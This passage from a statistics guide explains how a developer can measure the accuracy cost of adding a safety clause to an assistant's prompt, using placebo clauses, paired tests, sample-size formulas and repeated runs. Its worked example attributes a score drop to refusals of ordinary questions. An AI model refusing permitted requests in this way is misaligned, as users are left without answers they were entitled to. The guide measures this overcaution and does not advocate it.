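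### What placebo-controlled studies have found

Placebos have changed the interpretation of several results, although none of the studies below tested a safety clause.

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) examined whether information about errors helps small code models repair failed programs. İşcan preregistered the study, fixing its rules in advance. The models had four attempts at each of 40 hard programming tasks, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the public tests. A placebo prompt kept the task and the layout but replaced the facts about errors with a content-free block. The models solved 10 tasks with the real information and 12 with the placebo.

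İşcan's rules required the real information to beat a baseline by at least three tasks and the placebo by at least five. Beating only the baseline would have suggested that the improvement came from the form of the prompt. İşcan does not conclude that the two prompts work equally well, because the study did not test for equivalence. An early version of the placebo removed the programming task along with the error information, which would have given the real prompt an unfair advantage. İşcan found the fault in a pilot and corrected it.

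Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, used a much longer placebo. A small model answered competition maths problems correctly 15.5% of the time when given four wrong candidate solutions to each, and 27.7% of the time when given the same problems without candidates. Candidates did not have to be relevant to lower accuracy, since solutions to other problems, matched for length, lowered it by 16.4 points compared with a fresh attempt. Accuracy with the relevant candidates was 4.5 points higher than with this placebo (95% interval −1.8 to 11.8). The placebo's content still affected the model's answers, as 104 of the 192 wrong answers given with it repeated an answer shown in the irrelevant text. The prompts with candidates also averaged 18,722 tokens, against 218 without, so the size of the loss can't be used to predict the effect of a 21-word placebo.

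Li and colleagues used a placebo to test whether a gain in score came from shortening the conversation. Replacing a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" raised the final score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word until each reply regained its original length, the gain was almost the same, 0.068, in the same 264 conversations. Shortening is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although the interval for the difference, from −0.039 to 0.035, leaves room for a small effect of length.

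The team also ran a version of the identical-prompt comparison. A conversation that went badly the first time may go better on a second attempt even without an edit, so for 40 such conversations they compared edited replays with fresh unedited replays instead of the original recordings. Changing one earlier reply still raised the score, by 0.085.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) provides the closest counterpart to a placebo for a safety clause. It tested a warning to agents that a tool had silently returned a bad result. The placebo was the same warning, delivered after the next good result instead. Of 57 workflows, a model labelled Flash completed 12 without warnings, 16 with correctly timed warnings and 17 with the placebo. A model labelled Pro completed 14, 17 and 15 under the same conditions. Across both models, the completion rate was 0.9 percentage points higher with correctly timed warnings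 than with the placebo, with an interval from −4.4 to 6.1. The study had too few workflows to show whether the timing mattered.

No published study appears to have compared the effects of a safety clause and a placebo clause on task accuracy, so it is still unknown how much of any accuracy loss comes from the safety content and how much from adding text of any kind.

### What to hold fixed

The model version matters most, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated a skill that had no effect, and compared new runs with stored baseline runs made before the model improved. The improvement was large enough to raise an 82% chance of success to 88%. Every decision rule they tried wrongly approved the useless skill in 65 to 99% of cases. A developer who compares this month's clause prompt with last month's score could likewise credit the clause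 with the model's improvement, or miss a drop in performance caused by the clause because the improvement offset it.

The remedy is to run the prompts close together and in random order. The coding tool in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* went through ten releases during the experiment. Because the researchers built the two versions of each application back to back, both versions used the same release in 196 of the 200 pairs. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* shuffled the order of conditions separately for each item and each repetition.

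The temperature, output limit, available tools and parser (the program that extracts an answer from a reply) should also stay the same. A fixed parser can still favour one prompt. Farmanfarmaian initially marked each reply by its first answer. On problems with at least two correct candidates, showing whole solutions instead of only their answers raised accuracy by 16.1 points. When Farmanfarmaian marked a fresh set of replies by the last answer instead, the gain was 0.8 points. The developer should therefore choose the parsing rule using only replies from the carrier, before running the clause or the placebo. If the rule later proves faulty, the developer should re-mark every reply from every prompt.

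### Recording more than right and wrong

A safety clause can lower a score by causing mistakes, refusals, replies that the parser can't read or tasks that the model doesn't finish. These call for different repairs, so the developer should count them separately. The scores of 205 and 200 might break down like this:

| Outcome | Neither | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 205 | 200 |
| Wrong answer | 40 | 38 |
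| Refusal | 1 | 7 |
| Unparseable answer | 3 | 4 |
| Unfinished task | 1 | 1 |

Here the whole drop comes from refusals, so the developer might try a wording that tells the model to warn customers and still answer. Leaving refusals out of the calculation would hide the drop, because 205 out of 249 and 200 out of 243 are both 82.3%. The main score should include every question, with the breakdown beside it.

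An instruction to hold back can distort a result unrelated to safety. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) re-examined a claim that adding irrelevant documents to a prompt makes answers more accurate. The original prompt told the model to return "NO-RES" when it was uncertain, and many of the responses counted as Llama 2's errors were "NO-RES". When the researchers removed the instruction, the benefit of the extra documents disappeared.

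Refusals can also be partial, and a partial refusal may still give the customer a usable answer. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compared two ways of training a model to be safer, using harmless requests that look dangerous. The two models fully complied with similar shares of the requests, 60.2% and 59.1%, but they differed in how they refused the rest. The first refused 30.1% of all requests outright and 9.7% partly, while the second refused 39.9% outright and only 1.0% partly.

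A reply can also be readable but wrong. In one test in *The Constraint Tax* (2026), forcing a model to fill in a strict form lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. Every reply was valid both with and without the form, so counting unparseable answers would have missed the drop.

The number of unfinished tasks depends on the limits the developer sets. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, the security block raised Claude Code's median time to build an application from 180 to 350 seconds. With a five-minute limit, more than half of the applications built with the block would have counted as failures.

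Missing results need the same care, because a clause can change which cases researchers can score. In one part of *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 86% of the working programs written with security requirements resisted every attack, compared with 65% of those written without a security reminder. But more programs in the first group rejected the inputs that the attacks needed, so the researchers couldn't assess them. They could assess both programs in 17 pairs. In four of those pairs, only the program written without the requirements was insecure, and the reverse never occurred (p = 0.125).

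### The wording of the judge's prompt

When a language model judges the replies, the judging prompt is another source of variation. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one reply from each of six models to 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same replies under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a gap of 24.2 points. Some prompts differed in structure or in whether they gave the judge an expert persona, but rewording alone produced a gap of up to 20.1 points.

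These figures are ranges, so a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. The average gap over the six models was 13.4 points, and for GPT-4.1 it was only 2.1. Much of the instability came from requests involving copyright, where the gap was 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 or less in every other category. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so we can't tell from the study which judge prompt was right.

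The developer should fix the judge model and its prompt in advance and use them for every condition, even though marking an answer against an appliance manual leaves less room for interpretation than deciding whether a reply is harmful. The developer should give the judge the question, the correct answer and the reply, but not the system prompt. A safety warning in the reply can still reveal the condition, and the judge might penalise the warning as evasion. The developer can check for this by marking some replies by hand, especially those to discordant questions, which the model being tested answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under the other. If rewording the judge prompt changes the clause cost, the developer can't attribute that cost to the clause alone.

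### A crossed design

The most useful design for the developer is a crossed design, which tests each of several carrier wordings with the clause, with the placebo and with neither, all on the same questions. The example below uses four carriers to keep the table short. That makes 12 prompts, and an identical repeat of one carrier without an insertion brings the total to 13 runs of the test, or 3,250 answers. For each question, the developer shuffles the 13 prompts and runs them close together.

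The first column of scores comes from four of the carriers the developer has already tested. The other scores are invented to show the calculation.

| Carrier | Neither | Placebo | Clause | Total cost | Cost of inserting text | Cost of safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Variant 1 | 79.6% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Variant 2 | 83.2% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
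| Variant 3 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.0% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.3% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Subtracting within each row and then averaging gives a drop of two points in this example, 0.8 from inserting text and 1.2 from the safety content. This split is reliable only if the placebo text about a trade fair has no peculiar effect of its own. Using a second placebo on another subject in half of the carriers would test for such an effect, though less precisely than running both placebos in every carrier.

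The drop in score when the safety clause is added also differs between carriers, from 4.4 points in one to 0.4 in another. But with 250 questions and one run of each prompt, each drop has a standard error of about two points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap that wide.

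## How many questions and repeated runs a study needs

With 250 questions and one run of each prompt, the developer can measure the clause cost only to within a standard error of about two points. A more precise estimate requires a larger test. The required size is simplest to work out for one fixed carrier and one fixed clause, when the developer wants the cost in exactly that prompt.

### Why only the changed answers matter

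Each question gets a mark of 1 if adding the clause turned a right answer into a wrong one (a loss), −1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one (a gain), and 0 if correctness didn't change. These marks are the paired differences with the sign reversed, so losses are positive. Their average is the measured clause cost.

The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Here the square is 1 for a discordant question and 0 for any other, so the squares average to q, the share of questions that are discordant. The marks themselves average to d, the true cost. For n questions, then:

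variance per question = q − d²

standard error = √((q − d²)/n)

In the developer's test, 15 losses and 10 gains make 25 discordant questions out of 250, so q is 10%. The standard error is √(0.0996/250), or 2.0 points.

The formula doesn't include the model's accuracy. A question that the model gets right under both prompts, or wrong under both, adds nothing to the difference. Readers therefore can't calculate the precision of a paired comparison from the two scores alone. Scores of 205 and 200 could come from five losses and no gains, with a standard error of 0.9 points, or from 30 losses and 25 gains, with a standard error of 3.0 points. A study should therefore publish its counts of losses and gains.

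### The sample-size formula

To reach significance at the 5% level, the measured cost has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured costs scatter around the true one, and 80% of them are higher than the true cost minus 0.84 standard errors. The study therefore has 80% power when the true cost is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring this and putting in the standard error gives

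n = 7.84 (q − d²)/d²

| True cost | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,730 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |

Detecting a score drop half as large takes roughly four times as many questions, and doubling the discordant share roughly doubles the number needed. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. According to the table, when 10% of questions are discordant, 1,000 questions are enough to detect a three-point drop but only about half the number needed to detect a two-point drop.

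A study needs far more questions if each prompt gets its own set. At about 80% accuracy, each score has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per question, and the two variances add up to 0.32. Detecting a two-point drop in accuracy then takes 7.84 × 0.32/0.0004, or about 6,300 questions for each prompt, compared with 1,950 if the prompts share questions.

The formula also gives the minimum detectable effect for a given number of questions. With 250 questions, it is 3.9 points if 5% of questions are discordant, 5.5 points if 10% are, and 7.8 points if 20% are. The developer's test was therefore unlikely to show whether a two-point difference was real.

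Before using the formula, the developer has to choose d and guess q. The right d is the smallest cost that would change the decision to keep the clause. It shouldn't be the cost measured in a small first test, which could be far from the true cost.

A pilot can help estimate q, but a small one leaves a wide margin. Finding 25 discordant questions in 250 could mean a true share of about 7 to 14%, and at 14% detecting a two-point cost takes about 2,700 questions, compared with 1,950 at 10%. Without a pilot, the developer can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who found that the paired variance between two models is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. At 80% accuracy this gives 0.16, or about 3,100 questions for a two-point cost. Two prompts for one model will probably agree more often than two models do, so this estimate is probably higher than necessary.

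Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, applied nearly the same formula to quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. They compared full and shrunken versions of four models on four tests of 500 questions each. The largest change was a fall of 3.2 points. The minimum detectable effect was about 2.8 points if 5% of answers changed and 4.0 if 10% did. Whether 500 questions were enough to detect that fall reliably therefore depends on the share of answers that changed, which they couldn't calculate because they had kept only the total scores.

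They recommend writing down five things before a study: what the comparison covers, the significance level and power, the expected discordant share, the resulting minimum detectable effect, and a promise to keep the result for every question. If the discordant share is higher than expected, the researchers recalculate the minimum detectable effect and judge borderline results against the new figure.

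### What published tests can detect

Few published comparisons report a minimum detectable effect. When researchers have calculated one afterwards, it has often been larger than the main difference reported. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers the size of tests marked by a language model, cites an analysis in which the Machine Learning Society found that many published accuracy gaps were within the noise of their measurements.

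Even a very large test may not separate close scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for 36 comparisons. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as having answered separate sets of questions. A paired test might have found some of the three gaps significant.

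Two other recent studies calculated statistical power. *Music I Care About* (2026), which tests how well models perceive music, estimates that 300 questions are enough to detect a six-point difference. By the formula above, this is consistent with a discordant share of about 14%. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models don't mention, using 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs for each concept, and detected effects of 1.5 to 6.0 points. Of the 52 effects, 17 had a 95% interval that included zero, probably because the study calculated power for a paired test but used an interval for two independent samples, which is usually wider.

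More questions don't reduce the part of the error that comes from disagreement between judge models, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that significance tests on a judge's raw marks gave too many false positives. For right-or-wrong marks, closer agreement between the judge and people reduced the excess but didn't remove it. Arawjo's remedy is to have people mark a random sample of the replies, estimate the judge's bias from that sample and correct the whole comparison for it.

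### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Running the same questions again is often easier than writing new ones, but how much it helps depends on where the noise comes from. Miller splits the variance of a score into answer variance, which comes from the model answering the same question differently across runs, and question variance, which comes from the choice of questions.

If the developer collects K answers to every question and averages them, only the first part shrinks:

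variance of the score = (question variance + answer variance/K)/n

Suppose the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The question variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

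The same formula applies to a paired comparison. Question variance is then the extent to which the clause's effect differs between questions, and answer variance is the sum for the two prompts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The paper sets the question variance at 1/9, but its own assumptions give 1/12, which would make the figures 12.9 and 6.8.)

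The developer already has the numbers for this calculation. The eight repeated runs of the original carrier had a variance of 4 answers, or 0.016 per question. If the prompt with the clause is equally noisy, the answer variance of the comparison is 0.032, about a third of the total variance of 0.0996.

| Plan | Answers per prompt | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 questions, once | 250 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
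| 250 questions, five times | 1,250 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 250 questions, without limit | – | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 1,250 questions, once | 1,250 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

For the same number of answers, new questions are never worse than repeats, and here they are much better. Repeats make sense when good questions are scarce or expensive. They would also be enough if the developer cared only about these 250 questions, because the variance between questions would not add to the error.

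The developer can get a better estimate of the answer variance from the same eight runs by calculating the variance of the eight answers to each question and averaging it over the 250 questions, rather than comparing the eight total scores. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

Answer noise often makes up more than the one-third share in the developer's case. Wang's main finding is that it usually exceeds question noise when two models answer the same questions, so pairing and repeating work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models at about 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if a study uses neither method. Either pairing or averaging many answers lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers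 it to between 2 and 4.

The effect was larger still for two closely related models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Both models started from the same point but had different training afterward. The choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as varying answers did. With one answer per task, the difference between the models was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5. One model under two nearly identical prompts is also a close pair, so repeats may help there too, but Wang didn't test prompt edits of this kind.

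With enough repeats, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one that answers each true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough answers, a study will find that the second is better, yet both would score 100% if they answered each question many times and submitted the majority answer. The developer still has to decide how large a drop in performance from the safety clause matters.

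### Repeated runs for safety verdicts

The developer also needs to know whether the clause makes the assistant safer, and a single run can be misleading about that too. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three responses and 97.8% with ten.

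When Larsen compared responses at one temperature only, a single response's label matched the majority label of the five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the majority includes the response being tested. The judge also caused some of the disagreement. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets.

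To compare safety with and without the clause, the developer should average the rate of harmful responses over the repeats rather than rely on the majority label. If a model refuses a dangerous request four times out of five, the majority label is "refusal", but one customer in five still gets the dangerous answer.

### Why a lower temperature is no shortcut

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Take a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At the normal temperature, the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question always right or always wrong. The answer variance falls to zero, but the question variance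 rises to 1/4. The total is the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

Wang found this pattern in real comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer noise was larger than question noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

A lower temperature can also change the score itself. In Miller's second example, the model's chance of being right ranges from one third to 1 across questions. Its average score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

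The accuracy lost to the clause can change in the same way. Suppose the clause lowers the chance of a right answer to a true-or-false question from 95% to 75%. At temperature zero, the model answers correctly with and without the clause, so the test shows no loss. On another question, the clause lowers the chance from 51% to 49%. That hardly matters to customers, but at temperature zero the answer flips from right to wrong. The developer should therefore test at the temperature the assistant will use.

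If the model answers with a single token, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model gives to the right answer. This is a sounder way to remove answer noise and has the same effect as averaging over unlimited repeated runs. But a safety clause that changes how replies open can distort this score, and the method doesn't work for models that reason in writing before answering.

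### Questions that belong together

The formulas so far treat the questions as unrelated. But the developer may have written the 250 questions from 50 appliance manuals, five from each. If the clause makes the assistant overcautious about gas boilers, the assistant may start failing all five questions from the boiler manual. Those five failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Clustered standard errors account for correlation between questions from the same manual. The developer subtracts the average difference from each question's difference, adds up the results within each manual, and squares each manual's total. The developer then adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum, and divides it by the number of questions to get the standard error. If the differences within a manual have a correlation of 0.25, the variance roughly doubles and the standard error rises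 from 2.0 to 2.8 points, so the 250 questions give about as much precision as 125 unrelated ones.

Miller calculated clustered standard errors for single scores of Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the error by only 10%. Pairing removes the correlation between related questions that comes from some passages being harder than others, but not the correlation that comes from a clause affecting a whole topic.

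Repeated answers to the same question should also be grouped when calculating the standard error. If the developer runs 250 questions five times and treats the results as 1,250 separate questions, the standard error will be 0.9 points instead of 1.7.

### When there are only a few dozen agent tasks

Tests of agents are often small because each task takes a long time to build and run. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several examples, including MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions. If a fifth of the tasks are discordant, a 75-task test has a minimum detectable effect of about 14 points.

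At this size, the bell-curve approximation behind the formulas also starts to fail, and the developer should count outcomes directly. The standard method is McNemar's exact test, which earlier gave 42% for 15 losses and 10 gains. It ignores every question whose result didn't change and treats each of the others as a coin toss between loss and gain. The resulting probability is called a p-value.

This test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than six discordant tasks. Five losses and no gains give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063. Six losses and no gains are enough, but that is a 15-point drop on 40 tasks. The largest fall in *LPS-Bench*, 8.9 points, was a net loss of five tasks out of 56, so it could not have reached significance even if no task had improved.

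The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often it finds an effect that isn't there. With 10 to 30 pairs, this false-positive rate averaged about 1%, although the test allows 5%. They recommend a variant called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 situations they examined. For seven losses and one gain, the p-value falls from 0.070 with the exact test to 0.039 with the mid-p test. For five losses and no gains, the mid-p test gives 0.031, so both results become significant at the 5% level. For the developer's 15 losses and 10 gains, the p-value falls from 0.42 to 0.33, which is still not significant.

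Software doesn't always follow this advice. Chandrahas's library uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant questions and a corrected approximation for 25 or more. Fagerland and colleagues also advise against that approximation because it is too strict.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of a single model and found that the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the questions many times, also gave intervals that were too narrow. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method. Arawjo later compared more methods on tests with 15 to 100 questions and found that an interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case accuracy than the Bayesian one. Arawjo also advises against using the bootstrap below 100 questions, and against using any statistics below 15.

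The Bonett–Price interval applies the ordinary formula after adding one to the losses, one to the gains and two to the number of questions. For the developer's 250 questions, it runs from −2.1 to 6.0 points, almost the same as before. The adjustment matters more for 40 tasks. If no task's result changes, the ordinary formula gives a cost of exactly zero with no uncertainty, while the Bonett–Price interval runs from −6.6 to 6.6 points.

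Repeated runs are often the only practical way to make an agent test more precise. Suppose 40 tasks have an answer variance of 0.2 for the two prompts together and a question variance of 0.02. Running each task once under each prompt gives a minimum detectable effect of about 21 points, and running it ten times under each gives about 9 points. No number of repeats would bring it below 6 points.

Each task then has an average score instead of a single pass or fail, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The developer can use a permutation test on the 40 average differences. The test reverses the sign of each difference at random, repeats this many times, and counts how often the overall average is at least as far from zero as the one observed.

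## How many wordings a study needs

A study can estimate the clause's cost in one exact prompt or its average cost over reasonable wordings. If 10% of questions are discordant, 1,950 questions are enough to detect a two-point cost in one exact prompt. A study that tests only one wording can't estimate the average precisely, however many questions it uses.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-3, guidance on the statistics of AI tests. As NIST's *New Report* explains, benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for chance in which questions the test includes. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in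 generalized accuracy. Similarly, a clause has one average cost over the wordings tested and another over all acceptable wordings, and researchers should state which one their interval covers.

### A model of the clause's effect

Suppose the developer writes V carriers and asks the same N questions under each one, with and without the clause, R times. The cost measured on one question, in one carrier, on one run is

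cost = d + w + u + e

Here d is the clause's average cost, the quantity to be estimated. The term w is how far the cost in this carrier is above or below d, and u is the same for this question. The remainder, e, combines run-to-run noise with any effect specific to this question in this carrier. The clause-by-wording interaction is the spread of w across carriers.

Write W, Q and E for the variances of w, u and e. The study averages V values of w, N values of u and N × V × R values of e, and averaging independent values divides their variance by how many there are. So

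variance of the estimated cost = W/V + Q/N + E/(N × V × R)

Adding questions shrinks the second and third terms towards zero but leaves W/V unchanged. With a single wording, W/V equals W. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of repeated runs, because they reduce only the run-to-run part of E.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derived formulas of this kind for psychology experiments in which a sample of people respond to a sample of stimuli, such as faces or words. For one design, they plotted power against the number of people, up to 4,096, with 8 or 32 stimuli. Power levelled off at a maximum that depended only on the effect size, the number of stimuli, and how much the stimuli varied.

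Ignoring W also produces false positives. Psychologists call this mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the term to prompting studies that treat one generated answer as representative of a prompt. A safety-clause study makes the same mistake if it treats one carrier as representative of all carriers.

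Suppose the clause's effect averages zero across carriers, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The developer tests one carrier, and 10% of the questions are discordant. The result would be statistically significant on an ordinary test in about 12% of such studies with 250 questions, 45% with 2,500 and 80% with 25,000. Each of those significant results may be correct for the carrier tested, but it is a false positive if the developer presents it as the clause's average effect.

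### Why the spread of accuracy is the wrong number

The model has no term for how good each carrier is. The developer runs each carrier with and without the clause, so the carrier's own strengths and weaknesses cancel, and only the clause-by-wording interaction remains.

Accuracy can therefore vary widely between prompts even when the clause lowers it by the same amount in all of them. Suppose three carriers score 70%, 80% and 90% without the clause and 68%, 78% and 88% with it. The carriers differ by up to 20 points, but the clause lowers accuracy by two points in each, so testing any one of them would have given the right answer. Now suppose all three score 80% without the clause, and 80%, 78% and 76% with it. The wording noise is zero, but a developer who tested only one carrier could have found a drop of zero, two or four points.

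For this reason, the published ranges of accuracy across prompts are the wrong figures for planning a study of how much a clause lowers the score, and so is the developer's own wording noise of 1.7 points. The wording noise would matter only if the developer tested the clause in one carrier and measured the score without it in another. The difference between the two carriers would then add an error with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points (1.7 × √2).

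### A worked example

Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one wording and unlimited questions, the standard error is also 1.5 points. The minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors, as before, or 4.2 points. With ten wordings, the standard error falls to 1.5/√10, or 0.47 points, and the minimum detectable effect falls to 1.3 points. Detecting a two-point effect takes (4.2/2)² = 4.4 wordings, so a study needs at least five.

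Five wordings are too few in practice, because the figure of 2.80 assumes that the developer already knows the size of the interaction. Estimating it from a handful of wordings adds uncertainty, which a t-test accounts for. Under that test, five wordings give only about 60% power to detect a two-point cost, and reaching 80% takes seven. The table gives the minimum detectable effect in points, still assuming unlimited questions.

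| Wordings | Interaction known in advance | Interaction estimated from these wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | cannot be estimated |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A study meant to cover different wordings of both the clause and the carrier should vary both. The developer can do this without extra runs by giving each carrier its own phrasing of the clause. The interaction then includes the effect of the clause's phrasing, although the study can't separate that from the effect of the carrier.

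### How large the interaction might be

The 1.5-point figure is invented, and the published evidence on the real value is indirect. The closest case is *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026), which measured how often seven small open models dropped a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. Some prompts also included an instruction to verify the question independently before answering. Three wordings of this instruction reduced the share of wrong answers adopted by 13.8, 11.5 and 27.0 points. The standard deviation of those three effects is 8.4 points, about half of their average.

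In the same study, stating the wrong answer as fact instead of as a possibility raised the share adopted by 30.4 points. The 95% interval was 28.4 to 32.3 when Awuni and colleagues allowed only for the choice of questions. It widened to 20.7 to 42.0 when they also allowed for the choice of wordings, and they warn that three wordings are too few to represent all the others. These figures measure how often a model changed its answer under pressure, so they are weak evidence of the size of the interaction in an ordinary accuracy test.

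*PILAPS* (2026) measures how accurately models infer what a speaker means. Accuracy varied by only 0.26 points across its three prompt wordings with plain prompts, but by 1.52 points when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The effect of asking for reasoning must therefore have differed by at least 1.26 points between two of the wordings. A developer who checked only the plain prompts would have concluded that wording hardly mattered.

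*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In all six pairs tested, re-estimating persona effects after a change of wording gave better predictions than rescaling the old estimates.

### Messing's measurements

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate these sources of error. It uses a mixed model, a regression that estimates several sources of variation at once. The regression splits each score into the effects of the question, the prompt wording, the temperature and the language model, the interactions between pairs of these, and run-to-run noise. As in the formula for the clause, Messing then divides each variance by the number of questions, wordings, models or runs that the study averages over. The variances come from a small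 pilot, and the formula predicts how precise any larger design would be.

Messing compared these standard errors with naive ones, which count only the variation between questions. In applications to safety and political ideology, the naive errors were 53 to 70% too small. More data made the problem worse in a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing replaced the voters with a single judge model and a single prompt. The naive 95% intervals performed reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the right value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and prompt.

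Wording mattered much more on some tests than on others. On MMLU, accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3% across four prompt variants, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while the questions accounted for about 80%.

That small share depends on which prompts count as acceptable. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because all variants had to ask for the same answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

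Messing varied the judge model and the wording of the judge's instructions on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%, because the same change in wording affected judges differently. So wording can have almost no effect on average and still change the result of a particular comparison.

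Messing also estimated an interaction directly, using data from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The data covered 17 models run under six harnesses, which are the programs that supply an agent's system prompt and tools. Differences between models varied across harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals, which allow only for variation between reruns, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Changing a harness alters much more than rewording a prompt does, so a clause-by-wording interaction is probably smaller than 3.5 points.

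Most of these results concern a model's score rather than the cost of a clause, so they can't supply the value of W. They do show that wording can have a negligible effect in one test and a large effect in another, so the developer has to measure the effect for the assistant in question.

### Estimating the interaction from a pilot

The developer can begin with the crossed design described earlier, in which the clause lowered the score by 2.0, 1.2, 4.4 and 0.4 points in four carriers. The variance of these drops is 3.0, but part of it is chance, because each drop was measured on only 250 questions.

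To calculate that part, the developer needs E. Each question has four paired differences, one per carrier. The developer subtracts each carrier's average from its differences, calculates the variance of the four results for each question, and averages these variances over all the questions to get E. If E is 660 squared points, chance contributes 660/250, or about 2.6. That leaves 0.4 for the interaction, a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

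That estimate is almost useless on its own, because with only four carriers the data are compatible with an interaction anywhere from zero to about six points.

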